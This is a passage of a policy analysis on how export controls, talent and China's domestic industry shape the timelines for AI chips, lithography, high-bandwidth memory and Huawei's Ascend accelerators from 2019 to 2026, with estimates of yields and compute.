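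Employers rely on secrecy and contracts. ASML limits which employees can work on EUV systems and keeps information in separate compartments so that few people know the whole machine. After an employee leaves, European privacy law makes it hard to find out where they went, and contracts are hard to enforce against people in China.

Courts can be too slow to stop an expert from helping a foreign rival, even when the two countries are friendly. TSMC sued Liang over his work for Samsung, and in August 2015 Taiwan's highest court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung was already selling the chips he had worked on. A few years of an expert's help can replace a decade of trial and error, so a court order that takes four years comes after most of the damage is done.

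### Are a few hundred people enough?

Training times might not matter much if a frontier AI laboratory needs only a few hundred people. DeepSeek's V3 paper has 197 authors. The company classed 148 of them as research and engineering staff, and most of the others labelled data or worked on business and legal compliance. The R1 paper has 194 authors, including 18 core contributors. The same 31 people appear on all seven of the company's main papers. OpenAI was not much larger by this measure, with 265 authors on its report on the safety and abilities of its o1 model.

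For AI researchers, the objection is largely right. A country that trains many thousands of them can find a few hundred very good ones, and even a small, rich country could try to hire that many. A government therefore does not have to wait ten years for a new generation of graduates before it can have a serious AI laboratory. However, author lists leave out the people who built the data centres and made the chips, and a laboratory with 150 researchers draws on the ideas of many thousands of others worldwide. The small numbers also make each researcher more valuable. If 31 people form the core of a leading laboratory, a rival that hires away ten of them does real harm, which helps explain why China wants to hold their passports.

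Chipmaking takes far more people. Liang needed more than 2,000 engineers for process development alone, at a company that could buy its machines instead of building them. ASML, which makes lithography machines, has over 40,000 employees, not counting those of its suppliers. A state can recruit the leaders, but it has to train most of the workforce itself, and those people can learn only as fast as wafers move through the fab.

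### Can AI replace the people?

AI systems now write much of the code at leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research, so compute can do some of the work that used to require trained people. If this continues, a state short of researchers could compensate by running more copies of a good model, and the ten years it takes to educate someone would matter less.

Using AI to do researchers' work helps countries that have more chips than researchers, such as the Gulf states, which have money and energy but few AI specialists of their own. China trains about half of the world's leading researchers but is short of chips, so it would be replacing a resource it has plenty of with one it lacks. The United States gains most, because it has the compute and the strongest models. Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves, the gap between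 the leading powers and their followers could widen until middle powers can never catch up. In that case, a shortage of people would no longer be an obstacle, but a shortage of compute would be a greater one.

AI may also help chip engineers, though probably less. It may help lithography developers with code and simulation, and AI Futures Project suggests that automated researchers could learn more from each physical experiment. But a model cannot learn a fab's unwritten knowledge from public text, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel hold the most useful data and do not share it.

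Suppose a new process needs twelve rounds of trial wafers, one after another, at three months a round, or three years in total. If AI finds the causes of failure so well that the engineers need only eight rounds, the work still takes two years, because faster analysis does not move wafers through the fab any sooner.

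## How do export controls lengthen these delays?

Export controls lengthen these delays by taking away the option to buy. A Chinese company that could once have received accelerators within months of ordering them has to wait until someone in China can design the chip, make it and supply its memory. Instead of waiting one or two years for delivery of the most advanced lithography machines, China has to develop its own, which will probably take until well into the 2030s. The United States has added controls since 2019, often to close gaps left by earlier ones, and has loosened them several times. In early December 2026 Congress was considering a bill that could block sales of the older lithography machines that Chinese fabs still buy from ASML, and repairs to the ones they already have.

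### What the buyer has to do instead

A country that can buy finished accelerators doesn't need the skills to make them. If it can no longer buy them, it can still design its own chip and pay TSMC to make it, as Huawei did with its early Ascend accelerators. That takes a good design team and perhaps two or three years, since TSMC's customers now start working with it about that long before they need their chips.

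A control on chip manufacturing blocks this route too, and the buyer then depends on its own country's fabs. SMIC could take over some of Huawei's production because it already had ASML's immersion machines. A country without such a company would have had to build a fab first.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. If they can't sell to a country, its own memory makers have to learn to stack and connect chips, which SK Hynix has been doing commercially for more than a decade.

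Export controls on chipmaking machines stop a fab from growing. ASML's lithography machines are the best known, but a fab also needs equipment to deposit, etch and inspect each layer, and American and Japanese companies lead in most of it. Controls on parts and servicing can reduce an existing fab's capacity, because its machines wear out and drift out of adjustment. The owner can strip some machines for parts to keep others running, but it loses the capacity of each machine it strips.

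Chip designers lay out billions of transistors with software from Synopsys and Cadence of the United States and Siemens of Germany. A ban on this software does little harm at first, because installed programs keep working until their licences run out. It does more harm when designers move to a new process node that the old version can't handle.

These delays overlap because Chinese companies work on every layer at once. Suppose that, starting from 2026, domestic HBM took until 2029 to arrive in quantity and domestic immersion lithography machines took until 2035. The memory shortage would hold back accelerators for the first three years and the machine shortage for the next six, so the total delay would be nine years, rather than the twelve obtained by adding three and nine. But a control on one layer can also slow work on another. For example, a lack of good foreign inspection equipment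 makes it harder to test a Chinese lithography machine.

### The controls of 2019 to 2024

*Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, dates the controls on chipmaking equipment for China to 2019 and those on AI chips to 2022. The table adds the main steps between and after those dates, with the most important gap each one left.

| Date | Measure | What it left open |
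|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | US Commerce Department puts Huawei on its Entity List | TSMC can still make Huawei's chips |
| 2019 | Dutch government lets ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse | Immersion DUV machines |
| May 2020 | Commerce extends its rules to chips that foreign fabs make for Huawei with American technology | 120 days to deliver wafers already in production |
| December 2020 | Commerce puts SMIC on the Entity List and restricts goods "uniquely required" for 10 nm and below | Machines that can also make older chips |
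| October 2022 | Commerce requires licences for advanced AI chips, and for equipment going to advanced Chinese fabs | Nvidia chips with slower links; much Japanese and Dutch equipment |
| July–September 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict advanced equipment, including newer immersion machines | Older immersion machines |
| October 2023 | Commerce tightens its definition of an advanced AI chip | Nvidia's H20 |
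| December 2024 | Commerce restricts HBM, 24 more types of equipment and three types of software, and lists 140 more organisations | Much equipment made in Japan and the Netherlands, which get an exemption |

The Entity List names foreign organisations that suppliers may not serve without a licence. At first it covered mainly goods from the United States, so a chip that TSMC made in Taiwan usually fell outside it. In 2020 the United States extended the restrictions through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims control over goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Practically every advanced fab uses American machines, so the rule can apply to the chips they make.

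The effect of an export control can depend heavily on its wording, as with the phrase "uniquely required" in the SMIC listing. An immersion machine can make both 28 nm and 7 nm chips, so it is not uniquely required for either. SMIC was making 7 nm chips on such machines by 2022.

The October 2022 rule applied to the whole country instead of to named companies. It covered only chips that exceeded both a limit on arithmetic speed and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 and sold them in China as the A800 and H800, with almost the same arithmetic speed. A year later the Commerce Department replaced the link-speed limit with one on processing power per square millimetre, which covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory, which the rule didn't limit.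 The H20 is therefore poor for training models but quite good for running them. The 2024 restriction on high-bandwidth memory didn't apply to memory already mounted in a permitted accelerator.

### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which capped the compute that most countries could import, by default at about 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. That same month it agreed to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to CNAS. Policy alone had therefore changed the lead time for a large cluster by years within four months for a country that relies on imports.

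China's access to the H20 changed almost as fast. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip there, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. The Commerce Department also restricted sales of chip design software to China in May and lifted the restriction about six weeks later. Such a short ban delays hardly any chip designs, but it gives Chinese designers a reason to look for other software.

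After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the US government began considering applications case by case in January 2026, subject to security conditions. The chips travelled through the United States so the government could collect a 25 percent tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

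Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, estimate how much a change of this kind matters. They find that it could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. They also find that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI, has doubled every 1.43 years. The number of years of progress in a gap is

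years = 1.43 × log₂(gap)

which gives about six and a half years for the larger gap and a little over two and a half for the smaller. Measured this way, the change in policy gave back almost four years. But this compares single chips, and a buyer may be able to use more of the weaker ones. Memory has also improved much more slowly than arithmetic, so the gap in memory speed is smaller.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason. The announcement came a day after the government issued new export rules, and during a scandal over the suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips. Chinese companies lost access to the H200 within a year of getting it, although American policy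 still allowed licences for it.

The United States has also begun to control AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI company, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The interruption was temporary, and by November a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, was publicly available. Controls on models take away what a country could have used while building its own fabs and data centres, so the wait does more harm even though construction takes no longer.

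### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) in April 2026. In its original form, the bill would have barred companies such as ASML from selling immersion machines to named Chinese chipmakers or servicing the machines they already had. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. The bill would press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt the American restrictions and let the United States impose them on Dutch and Japanese equipment if those countries refused.

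Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that by December negotiators had replaced the bill's outright ban on servicing with a requirement to get American permission, and that allies would have 150 days to align their own rules. The servicing rule's effect would then depend on how many licences the Commerce Department granted. If it refused them all, SMIC's 7 nm production would start to suffer as soon as the company ran short of spare parts. No earlier control threatens as much of China's existing capacity. SMIC couldn't simply replace the machines it lost, because Chinese immersion machines are probably still six to nine years away from large-scale use at 7 nm.

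Congressional leaders planned to attach the bill and two others to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China, for at least 18 months, of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in foreign data centres. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved attaching all three bills, which Faisal describes as the last approval needed.

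The MATCH Act could still be delayed or blocked. Senator Ruben Gallego called it too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to try to stop it. He and his prime minister had promised to do everything they could to get it scrapped, because they think the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies export.

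### What gives the buyer time back

Export controls rarely take effect without warning. In 2020, Huawei had 120 days to receive chips that TSMC was already making. The Dutch government announced in March 2023 that it would restrict newer immersion machines, but ASML could keep shipping some of them until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. Part of the increase came from old orders that ASML was finally able to fill, but Chinese chipmakers clearly also bought what they could.

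The value of a stockpile depends on what is in it. A company uses up its HBM as it makes accelerators, so a stock that covers two years of production delays a shortage by two years. A lithography machine can work for decades if its owner can maintain it, and the machines bought in 2023 will still add to China's output in the 2030s. Advance warning therefore hurts the controlling state more when the controls cover machines, which helps explain why the MATCH Act would control servicing. If the defence bill became law at the end of December 2026 and the 150 days began then, they would run out at the end of May 2027. Few buyers could order and receive a new machine in that time, but buyers could take early delivery of machines already on order and stockpile spare parts.

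Gaps between allied rules have a similar effect. The United States restricted equipment in October 2022, Japan followed in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September. For most of a year, Chinese fabs could buy from Tokyo Electron some of the equipment that American companies could no longer sell them. Such gaps matter only where an ally makes a substitute. EUV machines have a single supplier, so one government's refusal in 2019 blocked their sale completely.

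Allies have less to gain than Washington from closing the gaps in export controls, and some could lose a lot. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue. In early December, Dutch members of parliament warned Congress that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. China can buy equipment during the months that consultation takes.

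Weak enforcement also shortens these delays. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. The case that has drawn the most attention involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and took part in an inspection of Megaspeed's premises that June (Mollman 2026, *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony*). The department put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026.

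Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any occurred. Even so, about two years passed between the first suspicion and the listing, and in two years the fastest AI chip on the market becomes more than twice as fast. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* quotes a source saying that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce". If that is right, the location tracking in the Chip Security Act would give officials better evidence but would not address their slowness to act on the evidence they already had.

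### Do controls speed up China's own industry?

Supporters of the controls argue that they delay China when a delay matters most. CNAS expects a lead in compute to reinforce itself, because whoever has the most can train better models and run more experiments. It therefore thought in 2025 that the gap between American and Chinese AI should widen as the controls took hold, though it also warned against relying too heavily on restrictions. Supporters add that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2019. It founded the Big Fund in 2014 and published its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. On this view, the controls slowed a programme that was already under way by taking away foreign machines.

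ASML, by contrast, has called the MATCH Act a terrible idea and argues that a blockade would speed up the development of Chinese equipment, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Taiwanese newspaper Digitimes. Nvidia's Huang has argued for years against giving up the Chinese market. Both companies would lose billions of dollars in sales, so their opinions are weak evidence by themselves, but there is a real mechanism behind them. As long as Chinese fabs could buy from ASML, SMEE found hardly any customers for its 90 nm machine and so had little chance to improve it. Subsidies can pay for a prototype, but they have a much harder time getting a good fab to use a bad machine when it can buy a better one. The controls made the most advanced fabs do so by cutting off their access to the better machines.

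Export controls may even have lengthened delays for fabs that they didn't target. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with other suppliers. The affected suppliers became more likely to stop dealing with Chinese customers, including those still free to buy. Chinese competitors could therefore win business that the controls hadn't closed to American suppliers. The study measures the effect on American companies, which lost about $130 billion in market value, so it doesn't show how much faster their Chinese competitors developed.

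The two views are largely compatible because they concern different years. Suppose that without further controls China would keep buying immersion machines abroad and would not have good ones of its own until 2045, but that a complete ban in 2027 would bring that date forward to 2035. The ban would leave China short of machines for eight years, but the United States and its allies would lose the ten years from 2035 to 2045 in which they could still have threatened to cut China off. Even if they agree on every fact about the chip industry, someone who expects AI to decide the balance of power before 2035 should accept that trade, while someone who expects a long rivalry should be much more reluctant.

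They do disagree about how far a ban brings the date forward. The best evidence would come from comparing similar products that came under control at different times. If the controls create the urgency, Chinese sales of a type of equipment should jump soon after foreigners stop selling it, while sales of uncontrolled types keep growing at their old rate. If Chinese policy creates it, sales of both should grow at about the same rate. Prices and total spending can't separate the two causes, because China has increased its subsidies in the same years that the United States has tightened its controls. The machines' capabilities also matter, because a rise in sales of Chinese machines for 28 nm chips is weak evidence of when China will have good machines for 7 nm.

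Lifting a control provides another test. If Chinese companies go back to the foreign product and the domestic one loses its customers, the control was protecting the domestic market. Sales in 2026 suggest that many companies would go back, since they spent $2.4 billion in one quarter on chips from a generation that Nvidia launched in 2022. But Beijing had already discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025 and set its quota for domestic equipment in new fabs late that year, so it can evidently protect Chinese chip and equipment makers without American controls. It might not have dared to do so in 2019, when they had much less to sell. They have more now partly because of the controls imposed in the following years.

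The argument that controls speed up Chinese industry is therefore fairly strong for equipment that Chinese companies could already nearly make and mainly lacked a willing customer for. It is weak for EUV, because China could never buy an EUV machine and so a Chinese maker had no foreign sales to replace. Seven years after the Dutch refusal, China's only known prototype had not made a working chip. Immersion machines lie in between, and the MATCH Act would test the argument for them. ASML's warning would have been right if SMIC lost ASML's engineers and Chinese machines were printing 7 nm layers in volume by 2030. If instead SMIC's output fell and the new machines were still making 28 nm chips, the ban would have caused the delay its supporters wanted.

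## How far has China got in making its own AI chips since 2019?

In 2019 Chinese companies could design AI accelerators, but no Chinese fab could make them. By late 2026 Chinese fabs were making the processors in large numbers, and Chinese memory makers were just starting to make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that goes beside them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, with a combined computing power less than 4 percent of the total for the chips Nvidia makes that year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's accelerators will have Chinese HBM.

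Huawei launched its Ascend 910 accelerator in August 2019, three months after the United States put the company on the Entity List. TSMC made the chip on a 7 nm process, while SMIC began volume production at 14 nm only that year. CXMT, now China's largest maker of DRAM (the working memory in ordinary computers), was producing its first chips. No Chinese company made HBM, which consists of stacked DRAM.

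### Money and coordination

The Big Fund raised about 139 billion yuan for its first phase in 2014, 204 billion for its second in 2019 and 344 billion for its third in 2024. The three phases total just under $100 billion, roughly what TSMC alone is spending on plant and equipment in 2025 and 2026. Local governments and state banks add their own money. In late 2025 the government also launched a National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, meant to mobilise up to 1 trillion yuan ($144 billion) for chips, AI and other advanced technology. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an essay in *American Affairs*, reports that the fund will invest over fifteen to twenty years, about as long as ASML needed for EUV.

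The third phase of the Big Fund has paid out slowly because earlier corruption scandals made officials cautious. Ministries also disagree about who should lead. The industry ministry, which oversees the Big Fund, supports many companies and worries that Huawei has too much influence. The state planning agency and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang back Huawei, which is at the centre of roughly 2,000 companies in the chip supply chain and about thirty organisations working on lithography. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants the industry to be about 70 percent self-sufficient by 2028.

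As coordinator, Huawei can press a good fab to try unproven Chinese machines, but it puts its own priorities first. SMIC has been under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs on machines it has to push past their intended limits, and the yields have been low and inconsistent.

Huawei is also building its own fabs. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. The study cites reports that these fabs could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. *Innovation under Pressure* is more cautious about the timing, because Huawei is a private company and outsiders can see little of what it builds.

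### From a phone chip to the Ascend 960

| Date | Chip | Who made the main parts |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Ascend 910 | TSMC |
| By 2022 | SMIC's first 7 nm chip, for mining bitcoin | SMIC |
| August 2023 | 7 nm processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone | SMIC |
| 2023 | Ascend 910B | SMIC and TSMC processors, foreign HBM |
| First quarter of 2025 | Ascend 910C | Many processors from TSMC, Korean HBM |
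| First quarter of 2026 | Ascend 950PR | SMIC processor, slower memory that is probably Chinese |
| Around the end of 2026 | Ascend 950DT in volume | SMIC processor, HBM from a source Huawei has not named |
| First quarter of 2027 (planned) | Ascend 960DT | SMIC processor |
| Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | Ascend 960PR | SMIC processor |

The bitcoin chip was small and simple, so it showed little about whether SMIC could make harder chips. Huawei's phone, released a little over four years after the Entity Listing, was much stronger evidence, because it sold in the millions and its processor is a complicated design. An accelerator is harder still to make, because its dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, are several times larger.

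Huawei first published release dates for its future accelerators in September 2025. Caixin Global's *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* (2025) gave late 2027 for the 960 and late 2028 for the 970. A year later Huawei brought the 960DT forward by three quarters and the 960PR by one quarter, and promised a 980 in 2029, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's annual conference.

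The earlier launch may not give China more compute. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters three weeks later that systems using the 950DT were still in testing and would ship in volume at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Jiemian News. The 960DT could therefore launch within months of the 950DT reaching customers. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* shows that the 960 does twice as many calculations a second as the 950DT, but it also uses twice as much memory, 288 gigabytes against 144. As long as HBM is the scarce part, Huawei gets the same total compute from a given supply of it whether it makes 950DTs or half as many 960s.

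### How SMIC makes 7 nm chips with older machines

An immersion machine prints 43 nm lines, and a 7 nm chip needs finer ones. SMIC's engineers make these by using each printed line as a mould. They deposit a thin film over the lines, etch it away everywhere except on the sides of each line, and then remove the line itself. This leaves two lines, each about half as wide as the original. If they do this twice, they get four lines for every one they printed, each about 11 nm wide. Further exposures cut the lines to length, and every cut has to land within a few nanometres of the right place.

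Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips, has about 224 million. SMIC's next process should increase density by about 20 percent, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

People disagree about what to call SMIC's N+3 process and about who made some of the chips. Trade press reported in December 2025 that SMIC had reached volume production at 5 nm. *Innovation under Pressure* mentions rumours in China at the time that any real 5 nm chips were coming from TSMC through intermediaries. It also notes that by early 2026 no teardown of a Chinese product had clearly found a 5 nm chip that SMIC had made at commercial scale.

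All this patterning lowers the yield. ASML counts nine lithography steps for a 7 nm chip made with EUV and 34 for one made with DUV. If each step spoiled 0.5 percent of the chips, 96 percent would survive with EUV and 84 percent with DUV. The extra steps also tie up more machines and keep each wafer in the fab longer, which slows the trials that would raise the yield.

SMIC does not publish its yields, but an example from Epoch AI shows why die size matters so much. It supposes that SMIC gets a 70 percent yield on a phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If defects fall at random, that means 0.26 of them per square centimetre, and larger dies do much worse:

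| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per accelerator | 2 | 2 |
| Area of each die (mm²) | 665 | 400 |
| Yield at 0.26 defects per cm² | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies per wafer | about 14 | about 50 |
| Accelerators per wafer | about 7 | about 25 |
| H100-equivalents per accelerator | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | about 5 | about 13 |

On these assumptions, SMIC gets more than twice as much compute from a wafer by making the weaker chip. This probably explains why Huawei's 2026 accelerator is less powerful than its 2025 one. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire suggested the drop in performance might mean that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC had made most or all of the earlier chips. Both explanations could be true, since Huawei had less reason to shrink its dies while it could use ones made by TSMC.

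### Etching, deposition and stacking

Multipatterning replaces difficult lithography with much more deposition and etching, where Chinese toolmakers have made more progress than in lithography. A fab runs many etching machines side by side, so it can test a Chinese one on a few wafers and compare the results without stopping the line. *Innovation under Pressure* reports that Chinese machines for etching, deposition, cleaning and measurement now work well with multipatterning. It expects that by 2028, even without government support, half the tools in every new Chinese fab could be made in China, which would have been inconceivable in 2022. The memory maker YMTC has had no American equipment since 2022 and CXMT none since January 2025, so Chinese toolmakers have been able to learn in both companies' fabs.

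But a count of domestic tools can overstate a fab's self-sufficiency. A fab that buys 90 percent of its machines in China still depends on ASML for every wafer if its lithography machines come from ASML.

Huawei plans to get past SMIC's limit on density by stacking two layers of transistors, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with a phone processor in 2026, for which it reports 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre. The first Ascend to use the technique is due in 2030. Stacking is much harder with large dies, because both layers have to work. Based on Epoch AI's figures, about half of the stacks made from two phone dies would work, but only about 1 percent of those made from two dies of 800 square millimetres. China can still import most of the machines that bond the layers, but Nvidia is likely to sell stacked processors in 2028, with much denser layers.

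### Dies from Taiwan and memory from Korea

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and was on course to ship 805,000 in 2025. These numbers may overstate the growth of China's own chip industry, because Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei bought the wafers, worth about $500 million, through another company.

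The 910B uses one die and the 910C uses two. If most of the 2024 shipments were 910Bs and 653,000 of the 2025 shipments were 910Cs, as Patel and colleagues estimate, Huawei needed about two million dies across the two years. Dies from TSMC could have covered all of this. SMIC also made Ascend dies in this period, but the shipment figures alone don't show how many. The Ascend 950 is therefore a better test of Chinese manufacturing than anything Huawei sold before it.

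The memory also came from a stockpile. The United States announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Chinese companies had expected the controls and built up about 13 million stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million, including seven million in that last month. The stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, which use eight stacks each.

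Patel and colleagues expected high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run short before processors did. They estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. *Innovation under Pressure* estimates about 70,000 for SMIC and close to 100,000 for all of China by the end of 2026. At 25 accelerators a wafer, 60,000 wafers a month would be enough for 18 million Ascend 950s a year, twelve times Huawei's likely accelerator output in 2026.

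The essay also quotes an outside analyst's upper bound of three million AI chips a year, based on 100,000 wafers with thirty good dies each. "A year" looks like a slip, because three million would be one month's output if the 100,000 wafers are a monthly figure.

SMIC can't give all its capacity to Ascends, because it also makes phone processors, which are smaller and more profitable, and chips for Huawei's competitors. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that its fabs were 93.7 percent full in the second quarter of 2026 and that it was raising prices. That figure covers all of SMIC's production, old and new, but fifteen Chinese chip designers were competing for its 7 nm capacity in particular by July, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). Processors, like memory, may therefore be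 scarce, although SMIC could make many more Ascends if it gave up other business.

### How many accelerators in 2026?

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026. They considered slower kinds of memory unsuitable for leading models. Huawei nonetheless used slower memory instead of HBM in the 950PR, which is meant mainly for the first stage of answering a question, when the chip processes the user's text. This stage needs a lot of arithmetic but depends less on fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that the 950PR will account for half of Huawei's production in 2026.

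| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM | 40,000 |

The last column converts chips to H100-equivalents, counting each 950 as 0.51 and each 910C as 0.76. The total is 870,000, close to Epoch AI's 880,000. Nvidia should make 5.9 million chips, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei therefore makes about a quarter as many chips, each about a seventh as powerful, which gives it roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's compute. Its output for the year has about 60 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2.

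Even this may be slightly too high. Xu said in October that there were not yet many 950PRs on the market. If the 950DTs reach customers only in 2027, deliveries in 2026 would fall to about 710,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 percent of Nvidia's. On the other hand, Huawei could make chips in 2026 and deliver them the next year, and the *Wall Street Journal* has reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. The estimate for smuggled HBM is the weakest part, since Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls it speculative.

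Prices suggest supply is very tight. Huawei recently raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60 percent and blamed scarce components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

Huawei has several Chinese competitors. *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, ranks Cambricon second, followed by Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and several start-ups that ship modest numbers. Cambricon's chips are popular with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The start-ups Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren have raised money on the stock market since late 2025. But all these companies are waiting for the same wafers and memory, so good designs add little to China's compute. Cambricon's sales fell short of expectations in the third quarter of 2026 as supply tightened. Epoch AI puts Huawei's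 share of domestic AI compute at about 80 percent, so China as a whole might make around 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, under 5 percent of Nvidia's output.

### Can CXMT supply the memory?

CXMT has progressed quickly in making ordinary DRAM, partly by hiring engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron and by stockpiling years' worth of equipment. HBM is harder to make because a plant has to thin the memory dies, make thousands of tiny vertical connections through them and stack them without breaking any layer.

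By August 2026 CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Its yields in October were only 20 to 30 percent, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), which cites a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources. One source said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT still planned to begin limited production by the end of the year because Chinese chip designers were so short of memory.

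CXMT's yield could rise fast. If the figures refer to finished stacks of eight layers, its 25 percent yield means that each layer succeeds about 84 percent of the time, since 0.84 to the eighth power is about 0.25. SK Hynix's 70 percent yield requires about 96 percent per layer. If CXMT closed that gap of twelve percentage points, it would get nearly three times as many good stacks from the same number of wafers. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that mass production could start in 2027.

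These reports are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's forecast that 240,000 accelerators will have Chinese HBM in 2026. Each accelerator needs four stacks, so CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, would have to supply about a million working stacks. Downing (2026) wrote on 25 November, in *China's memory giants have a record year*, that no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume yet. However, Huawei is shipping what it calls its own HBM and has not said who makes it. If the supplier is Chinese, the domestic industry is further along than CXMT's troubles suggest, but Huawei could instead be using foreign memory that it obtained earlier.

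### Why the gap is 200-fold, and how it changes by 2028

Epoch AI also calculates what Huawei could make if it had only Chinese HBM, with no stockpile, smuggling or slower substitutes. In 2026 that is about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's compute, a gap of roughly 200 times. The gap is the product of two ratios:

compute gap = (Nvidia's usable HBM ÷ Huawei's) × (Nvidia's compute per gigabyte ÷ Huawei's)

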